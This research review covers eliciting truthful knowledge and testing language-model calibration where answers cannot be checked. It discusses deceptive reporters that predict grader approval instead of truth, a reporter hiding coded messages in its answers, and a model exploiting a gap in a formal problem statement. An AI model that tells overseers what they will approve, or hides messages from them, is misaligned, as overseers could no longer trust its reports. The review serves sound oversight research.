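Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what a security camera will show after a series of actions. If a thief is going to put a fake diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must represent this somehow to predict the picture. The researchers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened.

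Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's internal representation of the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data doesn't favor the translator. Only the translator reports a fake that is good enough to deceive people.

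The argument also applies to confidence. The table shows how a model's confidence might differ depending on whether it has learned to report what is true or what people approve of.

| Answer | Confidence that it is right | Confidence that graders will approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to check | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Contains an obvious mistake | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long proof with a hidden gap | 0.10 | 0.90 |
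| Correct proof by an unfamiliar method | 0.90 | 0.30 |

If the training set contains only answers like those in the first two rows, both kinds of confidence get the same Brier score. The model would also look equally well calibrated with either kind on any test that people can grade.

A few wrong labels are enough to favor a model that predicts the graders' approval over one that reports its true confidence that an answer is correct. Suppose that 2% of the training answers are proofs with hidden gaps, and the graders approve them. On each of these proofs, the truthful model reports a confidence of 0.1 and gets a squared error of 0.81, while the model that predicts approval reports 0.9 and gets 0.01. If the two models give the same confidence on every other answer, the truthful model's average Brier score is worse by 0.016. This difference is small, but training consistently pushes the model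 to reduce it.

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that many reporters besides these two could answer all the training questions correctly. One example is a reporter whose confidence follows the consistency of its answers, a pattern Yax and colleagues found on unfamiliar topics, rather than the truth or a grader's likely judgment.

### Reasons to expect the truthful reporter

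Christiano and colleagues consider several reasons why training might produce the translator anyway. One is that the translator seems simpler, because it only needs to convert the predictor's concepts into ours, while the simulator needs a full model of how people reason. But they point out that the simulator's size depends only on people, while the translation may get more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like ours. If the predictor is large enough, the simulator could be the simpler of the two. Pretraining may also make simulation easier for a language model to learn, since it teaches the model to predict what people write.

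The translator may also need less computation. If a model has already found the gap in a proof, reporting it should take less computation than predicting how a mathematician would judge the proof. But that prediction may be easy on the questions used in training, and then the translator would save little. Christiano and colleagues find this argument more hopeful than the one from simplicity, because a well-chosen training set might give the translator a large enough advantage.

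Another approach is to compare answers across related cases. Suppose two proofs contain the same gap, but only one makes it easy to see. If a model's confidence predicts human approval, it would be low for the proof with the obvious gap and high for the other. People who knew that the proofs were equivalent could penalize the difference. But a model could learn to look consistent on whatever comparisons people make, though Christiano and colleagues concede that this objection is far from conclusive.

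In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited other solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found a possible failure in each main family of ideas. For example, several people proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help another AI system. But a reporter could earn that reward by hiding a code in its answers to questions that people can't check.

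These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works however the model reasons, and Christiano gave about a 50% chance that one exists. Ordinary training might still produce a truthful reporter in most real models, but experiments would have to test whether it does.

### Looking for truth inside "quirky" models

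To test this, researchers need questions that they can grade but the method under study can't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) created this situation artificially.

1. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve sets of true-or-false questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, the model called a sum true for Bob if its first digit was one too high.
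2. They labeled the easiest quarter of each set as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.
3. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. It saw only Alice's easy questions.
4. They tested the probe on Bob's hard questions, where the model's own answers were unreliable.

The best type of probe, trained on Alice's easy questions, had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to follow Bob's mistakes had 0.53, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's questions had 0.87 on her hard ones. The easy-trained probe recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores. When the questions changed from Alice's to Bob's but did not get harder, the best method recovered 89%.

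This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth internally while giving a different answer, and that easy questions can be enough to find that representation. But the result varied by task and by layer. The same type of probe recovered 92% of the difference in judging whether reviews were positive but only 40% on science questions. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

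The experiment is easier than the real problem because the researchers trained the models on correct answers for Alice to hard questions as well as easy ones. Nobody could provide such answers for questions past the verification limit. The false answers also came from simple rules tied to a name, so the experiment tested whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, not whether it would follow what a human grader finds convincing. A probe with an AUROC of 0.79 could still be badly overconfident.

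### Later tests of probes

The evidence since then is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes can carry over reasonably well to new kinds of question after limited training. But Wen and colleagues found that a probing method that had detected deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) did no better than chance on the misleading answers that arose from RLHF.

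The most direct follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), tested methods that use no labels and probes trained on easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. One task was to pick the correct solution to a math problem from two candidates. Adding a note that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation had much less effect. Agreement is closely related to approval, so this suggests that a method meant to find truth can instead pick up what somebody believes.

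Similarly, when they asked about the factual correctness of politicians' statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The probe trained on number comparisons did well at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones with a 70-billion-parameter model (AUROC 0.87), but less well with an 8-billion-parameter model (0.67).

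*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different way to get past the limits of human graders: train a model on judgments of varying quality, tell it how good each evaluator is, and then ask it for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. For confidence, this could mean learning how approval changes from weak graders to strong ones and extending the trend. But if even the strongest graders miss the same hidden gaps, the model's prediction of an ideal judgment may miss them too.

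Canavan and colleagues also tested confidence directly by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give scores near the extremes for the mathematics and near the middle for the politics. Some methods distinguished right solutions from wrong ones well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But in every method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean that the method was as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. The test is somewhat artificial because the two kinds of statement differ so much. Still, the researchers could detect the overconfidence only because they knew which statements had no right answer, and they warn that without such labels, a method could keep failing without anyone noticing.

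## What happened when models stated their confidence on open problems?

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on 100 conjectures, which are mathematical statements that nobody is known to have proved or disproved. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to settle each one, and then had it try. They counted a failure if it found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so they could test its calibration without already knowing whether each conjecture was true.

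### A hundred conjectures

The conjectures came from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes such as soap films. The team included specialists in the field who could judge the model's solutions.

1. On 12 August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The researchers asked for 50 little-known conjectures and 50 somewhat better-known ones. The list left out famous problems.
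2. The model gave each conjecture a confidence, from 0.50 to 0.99, that it would find a complete proof or counterexample.
3. Until 1 September, copies of the model worked on all 100 conjectures. They could search the web, run calculations and review each other's work.
4. A separate copy checked each claimed solution. Every accepted solution also has a version in Lean, the programming language for proofs.

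The researchers then removed 13 conjectures. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its confidences. The model had solved two of these itself while preparing the list, and mathematicians had published solutions to the other six, five of which the model had listed as open. Three more were too unclear to be true or false. For the last two, the researchers' version of the problem left out some conditions, and the model had exploited the omission.

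On the remaining 87 conjectures, the model's mean confidence was 61.7%, which would mean solving about 54. It solved nine, or 10.3%, so it was overconfident by about 51 percentage points.

| Confidence | Conjectures | Mean confidence | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
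| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model was overconfident in every band, so its expected calibration error equaled the overall gap of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored with a confidence of 0.5 in every conjecture. A constant confidence of 0.103 would have scored 0.093, though nobody could have known to choose 0.103 beforehand.

Chance can't explain a gap this large. With nine successes in 87 attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%. The exclusions also make little difference, since counting all 100 conjectures, with 13 successes, gives a calibration error of 0.494.

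Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible reduction as a proof. A reduction shows that a result would follow from a simpler statement, which someone still has to prove. The conjecture with 90% confidence depended on a set of inequalities that the model couldn't prove. Another, with 85% confidence, depended on whether two quantities were positive or negative, which the model couldn't determine.

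### A forecast of success

The model stated these confidences before it started work, and the researchers didn't ask it to rate its finished proofs. So the study doesn't show how far to trust its confidence in a proof it has written. A model could be far too optimistic about what it can prove and still be good at recognizing a failed proof. The model in this study reported only partial progress on most of the conjectures it failed to settle.

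An episode from February 2026 suggests that finished proofs can be hard to judge too. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had kept their solutions private. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company at first thought the model's proof for one problem was likely correct, but concluded after outside analysis that it was wrong. The initial judgment was the company's, not a confidence that the model stated.

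### Could the model tell which conjectures it would solve?

The AUROC was 0.714, above the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.75 (23.5%), and five of the other 70 (7.1%).

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence of overconfidence. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 87 conjectures, the top 17 would have contained four or more of them about 7% of the time. The successes also weren't independent. One argument settled two related conjectures and another settled three, so the nine came from about six separate ideas. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such relationships, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5.

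Ranking by confidence also failed on the better-known half of the list. The model solved only one of the 46 better-known conjectures that were open at the start, and it had given that one a confidence of 0.50, the lowest allowed. Its mean confidence was about 58% on these conjectures and 65% on the 46 lesser-known ones, of which it solved eight. Mean confidence was about 7 points lower on the better-known conjectures, while the success rate was 15 points lower. This resembles experiments in which confidence falls more slowly than accuracy.

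The researchers also didn't record how much effort went into each conjecture. If the model worked longer on the ones it rated highly, its confidence may have partly caused its success.

### Choosing only high confidences

The model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance. If it had been perfectly calibrated on all the conjectures it considered, it would also have been calibrated on the ones it kept, because calibration has to hold at every level of confidence. But if its confidences were noisy, it would have kept mostly conjectures whose chances it had overestimated.

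For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,000 conjectures. It states 5% confidence for 900 of them and 55% for the other 100. Its mean confidence is 10%, so it isn't overconfident on the whole set. But a list of the conjectures it rated above 50% would contain only the 100 overestimates, and on those the model would be overconfident by 45 percentage points.

The study can't show how overconfident the model is about open conjectures in general. The request for exactly 100 conjectures may have added to the overconfidence, because a model that runs out of good candidates has to raise some confidences to fill the list. Nearly half of the conjectures were in the lowest band, where the mean confidence was just above the minimum. But mathematicians are likely to ask a model which problems it can probably solve, and for that question the study is a fair test.

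The size of the gap also depends on what the model was predicting. The paper describes one or two focused sessions, but the model's original list assumed that someone would work on each problem for several weeks. With more time, the model might have solved more than nine, but it would have had to solve about 45 more to justify its confidence. The study also covers only one model and one field.

### What Lean checked

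Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step of a proof, can't be misled by a persuasive mistake as a human grader can. Khaitan and colleagues' 13 Lean files totaled about 13,000 lines, and none contained an unproved step or a nonstandard axiom. But the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, so people still have to judge several other things.

One is whether the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. A conjecture on the list concerned functions $f$ of two variables that satisfy

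$$\sum_{i,j} f^{ij}\, w_{ij} = 0, \qquad w = (\det D^2 f)^a,$$

where $a$ is a fixed number, $w_{ij}$ are the second derivatives of $w$, and $f^{ij}$ are coefficients that depend on $f$. The researchers' version allowed $a = 0$. In that case $w$ equals 1 everywhere, its derivatives are zero, and the equation holds for every $f$ in question. The model offered $f = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2) + x^4$ as a counterexample, and Lean accepted it. The answer is correct for the problem as written and useless for the problem that mathematicians had in mind.

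To catch such differences, the researchers had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the source. This check found errors in earlier drafts, including a missing conclusion. The second model eventually approved all 13 files, including the one with $a = 0$, presumably because the Lean statement matched the researchers' flawed version.

People also have to judge what a Lean proof assumes. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, lacks much of geometric analysis, so the files take some results as given. The proof that settled two conjectures about magnetic fields assumes a compactness theorem that Mathlib doesn't contain. All nine counted solutions assume some outside result or formula. The four files that assume nothing are all counterexamples, and none is among the nine. Two answered problems that had been solved before the study's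 starting date, and two answered the wrong problem.

Finally, Lean can't tell whether a proof is new. The paper acknowledges that ruling out earlier solutions would take further literature searches.

Such mistakes would hardly affect the main result, because they can only reduce the number of successes. If two of the nine solutions were flawed, the success rate would fall from 10% to 8% and the model would be slightly more overconfident. Mistakes could change the ranking result more, because it depends on which nine conjectures the model solved.

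### When no proof checker is available

Most open questions can't be put into Lean. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, on subjects from mathematics to history and science fiction. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, had attracted interest and were hard according to two AI models. People then made the final selection.

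Nie and colleagues had no answer key, so they used *validators*, procedures in which language models decide whether to approve an answer. In their main validator, a model first guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether the answer was correct and complete. The model repeated each check several times, and the validator rejected the answer if any verdict was negative.

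Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers to test how well validators worked, so they used 500 from Humanity's Last Exam and hid the answer key from the validators.

| Validator | Correct verdicts | Approved answers that were right | Right answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, three stages | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
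| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must approve | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

Judging from the figures, about 13% of the answers were right. With the simple prompt, the answers Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved were hardly more likely to be right than the others. The last validator was much better, but most of the answers it approved were still wrong. The share of correct verdicts is misleading here because a validator that rejected every answer would have scored about 87%.

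Even the 40% would not carry over to harder questions. Let $m$ again be the share of answers that are right, and $a$ and $b$ the shares of wrong and right answers that the validator approves. Then

$$\text{share of approved answers that are right} = \frac{b\,m}{b\,m + a\,(1-m)}.$$

The last validator approves 24.6% of correct answers ($b$) and, by calculation, 5.5% of wrong ones ($a$). If those rates hold but only 5% of all answers are correct, the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 40% to 19%. If 2% are correct, it falls to 8%. To know how likely an approved answer to an unsolved question is to be correct, we would have to know how often models answer such questions correctly, which is what we wanted to find out.

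Many validators also overrated answers from their own model or from models by the same developer, though the three-stage version of o3 largely avoided this. The top-ranked model varied by validator, and four different models came first under at least one.

On the 500 unsolved questions, the main validator approved at least one answer to 144. Experts and the people who had asked the questions checked answers to 91 of these and found correct answers to ten, or 11%. Invented references were a common fault. The share of all 144 questions with a correct answer would be 44% if all 53 unchecked questions had one, and 7% if none did. The validators gave verdicts rather than probabilities, so this isn't a calibration error. But anyone who took approval to mean that an answer was probably right would have been badly overconfident.

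### The large releases of 2026

Since these studies, AI models have solved many more open problems, which could in principle provide much better evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026), a technology blogger, noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems in total. A rumor is poor evidence, but if this one is right, the success rate was about 2%.

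On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems had full solutions and another 27% had solutions to special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. When the paper was written, four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs.

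OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists what else the company published, including ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing costs and statistics on the number of problems attempted. It doesn't mention any confidence estimates for individual problems, and the manuscripts alone can't show whether the model was calibrated. A model that gave each of the 4,000 problems a 6% chance of a full solution would have been perfectly calibrated, and one that gave each of them 60% would have been overconfident by 54 percentage points, but both could have produced the same manuscripts.

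Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a benchmark of open problems, describes earlier AI results as an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to mathematical research. Because we know the number of attempts in OpenAI's release, we can also calculate a success rate, though only for one model on the problems that OpenAI chose. The corrections give a minimum error rate for finished proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and two others that depended on it. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs. Together these are about 2% of the manuscripts, but people may find more errors in the ones without Lean proofs.

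A developer could turn such a release into a calibration test just by recording, before each attempt, the model's confidence that it would solve the problem, and then publishing the whole list, including the failures. With 4,000 problems, the results would be far more precise than those from 87 conjectures. For example, if the model gave each of 400 problems a 10% chance of being solved, solving about 40 would be consistent with good calibration.

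### Questions that people settle later

Another way to get labels is to have a model state its confidence in answers that nobody can check today, then grade the ones people manage to settle over the next few years, although those would not be a random sample of all the answers.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 40% confidence, and 40% of them are right. The table shows how well calibrated it would look if people were more likely to settle right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse.

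| Right answers that people settle | Wrong answers that people settle | Share right among settled answers | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 30% | 18% | +0.22 |
| 30% | 10% | 67% | −0.27 |

The answers that people manage to check can be skewed toward right ones or wrong ones. Nie and colleagues warn that the checked answers in their project lean toward wrong ones, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than to show that it is right. One invented reference or failed step can be enough to reject an answer, but confirming one may require checking all of it.

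In mathematics the bias can go the other way, because a correct proof settles the question, while a failed attempt usually leaves it open and therefore out of the sample. By the end of the conjecture study, 12 of the 87 conjectures had been solved, nine by the model and three by other people. The model's success rate on those 12 was 75% and its mean confidence was between 65% and 75%, so on them alone it would look well calibrated or slightly underconfident, but over all 87 it was overconfident by 51 percentage points.

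The problem is worse because people tend to settle easier questions first, and models are usually better calibrated on those. Nie and colleagues also note that some of their questions may have been unsolved only because few people had tried them. Such questions are more likely to be answered soon, and they may have little in common with questions that experts have failed to answer for decades.

Khaitan and colleagues avoided this bias by fixing the list in advance and counting every conjecture on it, whether or not anyone settled it. They could do this because the model was predicting whether it would solve each conjecture, so an unsolved one counted as a failure. If the model had given the probability that each conjecture was true, the 75 that remain open could not have been scored.

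For questions of that kind, researchers could choose some open questions at random and try unusually hard to settle all of them. This would remove the bias toward convenient cases, but not the uncertainty about the questions they still can't settle. If experts settle 90 of 100 questions and the model is right on 45 of those, its accuracy on the whole set is between 45% and 55%. If they settle only 20 and the model is right on 10, its accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

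## How can confidence be tested where answers are missing?

Open questions may take decades to settle, but researchers can test a model's confidence sooner. They can hide known answers from the model, check whether its confidences are consistent with one another, compare it with a better calibrated model, or use AI systems to help people check answers they couldn't check alone. Answers that no one has marked right or wrong can't establish calibration on their own, so each approach rests on an assumption that may be false.

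### Hiding known answers

Researchers can imitate the verification limit with questions that people already know how to mark.

1. Sort the marked questions by difficulty.
2. Choose an artificial limit and hide the answers to every question above it.
3. Calibrate the model with the answers below the limit, and predict how well calibrated it will be above it.
4. Uncover the hidden answers and compare the result with the prediction.
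5. Move the limit and repeat.

Kordi and colleagues' ten difficulty levels would allow nine such limits, and LifeEval would allow many more because its difficulty varies continuously. In Kordi and colleagues' experiments, training improved accuracy less as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew, so a calibration method should be tested on questions just above each limit and on questions several levels past it.

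Existing studies of calibration training each provide one test of this kind, though the test questions often differ from the training questions in topic as well as difficulty. When Wang and colleagues added an extra training stage called CalibSFT, the gap between confidence and accuracy on LiveBench's reasoning puzzles fell from 29 points to 8. Much larger errors remained on the hardest general-knowledge sets, so someone who had tested only on LiveBench might have wrongly concluded that the method works on hard, unfamiliar questions.

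Success at several limits would be better evidence, because it would show that a method keeps working as questions get harder over the range tested, and how quickly its errors grow with distance from the limit. But even if the real limit were like the artificial ones, a few successes would be weak evidence. If results at different limits were independent, a method that fails at one limit in five would still pass five in a row about a third of the time. Results at neighboring limits aren't independent, because they share many questions.

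The artificial limits also differ from the real one because researchers hide the answers only from the calibration method. Developers may have trained the model on those answers or on answers to similar questions. Past the real limit, nobody has such answers to train on. A closer test would keep hard questions out of the model's training altogether, which only its developers could do.

A method can also work when researchers withhold the answers, but for a reason that no longer applies when nobody has them. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested people on difficult questions whose answers only the researchers had, and found that people who could talk to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they had more than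 one exchange with the model. It suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy helps only while people know things that the model doesn't.

A failed test is easier to interpret than a successful one. If a method can't predict calibration past limits that researchers chose themselves, there is little reason to rely on it past the real limit, where answers can't be verified.

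### Checking whether confidences fit together

If a model gives a conjecture a 60% chance of being true and a 60% chance of being false, its confidences are too high, and we can see this without settling the conjecture. Exactly one of the two statements is true. In any set that contains $n$ claims along with their negations, half of the statements are therefore true, and the overconfidence over the whole set is

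$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(A_i) + p(\text{not } A_i) - 1}{2}.$$

When a multiple-choice question has exactly one right option, a model's confidences in the options should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of four options as the model's own answer, and the confidences added up to two or three times that. On average across the options, the models were therefore overconfident by about 25 to 54 points, whichever options were right.

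Passing such a test means much less. Suppose that conjecture B follows from conjecture A, and that both are false.

| Statement | Confidence | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | false |
| not A | 0.10 | true |
| B | 0.95 | false |
| not B | 0.05 | true |
| A and B | 0.90 | false |

These confidences are coherent. The confidences in each claim and its negation add up to 1, B gets at least as much confidence as A, and "A and B" gets exactly as much as A. Yet the model favors the wrong side every time. Over the first four statements, its overconfidence is zero and its expected calibration error is 92.5 points.

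*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned such rules into a general test. The researchers began with chess programs, which play far better than any person. Rotating the board doesn't change the game if there are no pawns and castling is impossible, so a program should give both versions of the position the same score. They tried this on 200,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Its scores for the two versions differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In those 0.09% of cases, even a beginner could tell that at least one of the scores was badly wrong.

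They also asked language models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. The table shows the share of cases with an inconsistency above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording makes no difference | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
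| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Bayes' rule requires that the chance of A given B multiplied by the chance of B equal the chance of B given A multiplied by the chance of A. GPT-4 did much better than the older model on the simpler checks but not on the Bayes' rule check. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question almost removed the contradictions between its probabilities for events and for their negations, but didn't make it more coherent in general.

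Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no violation doesn't mean there are none. A search they designed to find inconsistencies in Leela found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling did. Dragonevskiy notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) that checking a large set of statements for coherence is computationally intractable in general, so practical tests cover only small groups of related claims.

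### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Passing a coherence test would be more informative if coherent models also tended to be accurate. Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using forecasts whose outcomes were already known. They measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For example, if a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader could sell it bets on both at those odds and profit whoever won.

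On questions from prediction markets, forecasters' inconsistency on a check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with their Brier scores, so more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. On questions based on news articles, the correlation was 0.71. The negation check was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

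Some of this relationship exists because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers needed known outcomes to find the link between coherence and accuracy, and the events all took place within a few months, so they can't be sure that the link holds for more distant events. They have also published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve by 2028, which will allow a test over a longer period.

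Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular kinds of contradiction. The adjusted forecasts did better on checks for those contradictions, but they did not reliably improve on other consistency checks or in accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. Even a useless forecaster that always gives 50% passes several of the checks.

Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated trader that bet on their contradictions. The trader's profits from negations fell to about a hundredth, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative confidences. Adding a calibration term, which requires some known answers, fixed this. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, contradictions almost disappeared, but confidence in most statements rose nearly to 1. Training for coherence alone can't prevent such overconfidence, because a confidence of 1 in a claim and 0 in its negation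 is coherent even when the claim is false.

### Comparing a model with a better calibrated one

Two models' confidences can also contradict each other. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such contradictions to correct a strong but overconfident model with the help of a weaker but better calibrated reference model.

In an example from Kong and colleagues, a strong forecaster and a reference forecaster each estimate the chance that investments will double in value. The strong forecaster says 10% for half of the investments and 70% for the other half, so if it is calibrated, 40% of all the investments will double. The reference forecaster says 50% every time, so if it is calibrated, half will double. Kong and colleagues call two forecasters *mutually calibrated* if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated at once. These two are not mutually calibrated,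 because the share of investments that double can't be both 40% and 50%.

A trader could profit from the disagreement by betting with each forecaster at odds they consider fair. The table leaves out the small bonus that would persuade each forecaster to accept the bet.

| Strong forecast | Outcome | Trader's gain from the reference | Trader's gain from the strong forecaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
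| 10% | doubles | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| 10% | doesn't double | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 70% | doubles | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 70% | doesn't double | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The outcome makes no difference to the trader. The two groups are equally large, so the average gain is 0.1 per investment, which equals the gap between 50% and 40%.

The correction removes this gap while changing the strong forecasts as little as possible. Kong and colleagues consider all the forecasts that could be calibrated if the reference is calibrated, and choose the ones closest to the strong forecasts, a step called *projection*. In the example, the two corrected forecasts must average 50%, and the closest such pair to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%. If half of the investments do double, the Brier score improves by 0.01, whichever ones they are.

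This guarantees an improvement but does not guarantee good calibration. If 80% of the investments in the low group doubled and only 20% of those in the high group did, the reference would still be calibrated, but both corrected forecasts would be off by 60 percentage points.

The method needs no labels, only both models' confidences on the same questions. Kong and colleagues tested it on three families of models with 8 billion parameters. In each family, the strong model was post-trained, and the reference was its base model, which tends to be less accurate but better calibrated. The table gives expected calibration errors in points. The last column shows errors after *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that adjusts all confidences with one number learned from labeled answers.

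| Questions | Model | Reference | Strong model | Corrected without labels | Corrected with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | Ministral 3 8B | 5.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen3 8B | 6.1 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
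| CommonsenseQA | Ministral 3 8B | 13.5 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 11.1 |

Kong and colleagues report a reduction of over 40% on common benchmarks, and in these six cases it ranged from 47% to 87%. The strong models kept their accuracy. The method even worked for Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the reference was only slightly better calibrated than the strong model.

When nobody can mark the answers, it is hard to know whether the reference is calibrated. If only 20% of the investments double, the reference is overconfident by 30 points, and raising the forecasts to 20% and 80% makes the Brier score worse by 0.05. The correction worsens the score whenever fewer than 45% of the investments double. Kong and colleagues show more generally that an error in the reference reduces the guaranteed improvement and can eliminate it. They recommend using earlier knowledge or a small labeled set to choose a reference,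 but when answers can't be verified, there are no labels to confirm the choice. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions like those in the table is little evidence that a base model is calibrated on research problems.

A reference that always gives equal probabilities to the answer options would stay calibrated however hard the questions were. If researchers shuffle four options, exactly one of which is right, each position has a 25% chance of holding the right answer. Kong and colleagues tried a dummy reference of this kind, and it reduced calibration error much less than the base models did. It is reliable because it contains no information about the questions, but for the same reason it can correct little.

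### Helping people check more

Researchers can try to produce labels where none exist. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find an error alone will recognize it once the opposing system points it out.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of debate that Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed in 2024. One system claims that a long computation gives a certain result and reports the steps in order. The other may object to any step. If it objects, the judge checks only that step, and that check decides the debate. A system defending a true claim can win at least two thirds of the time against any opponent, even though the judge never checks the whole computation.

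The guarantee applies only if the question can be split into steps the judge can check and small errors in those steps can't change the result much. It doesn't cover a proof whose disputed step humans can't judge.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. The table includes a common comparison in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

| Study | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
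|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues | conversation with a model | 55% | 71% |

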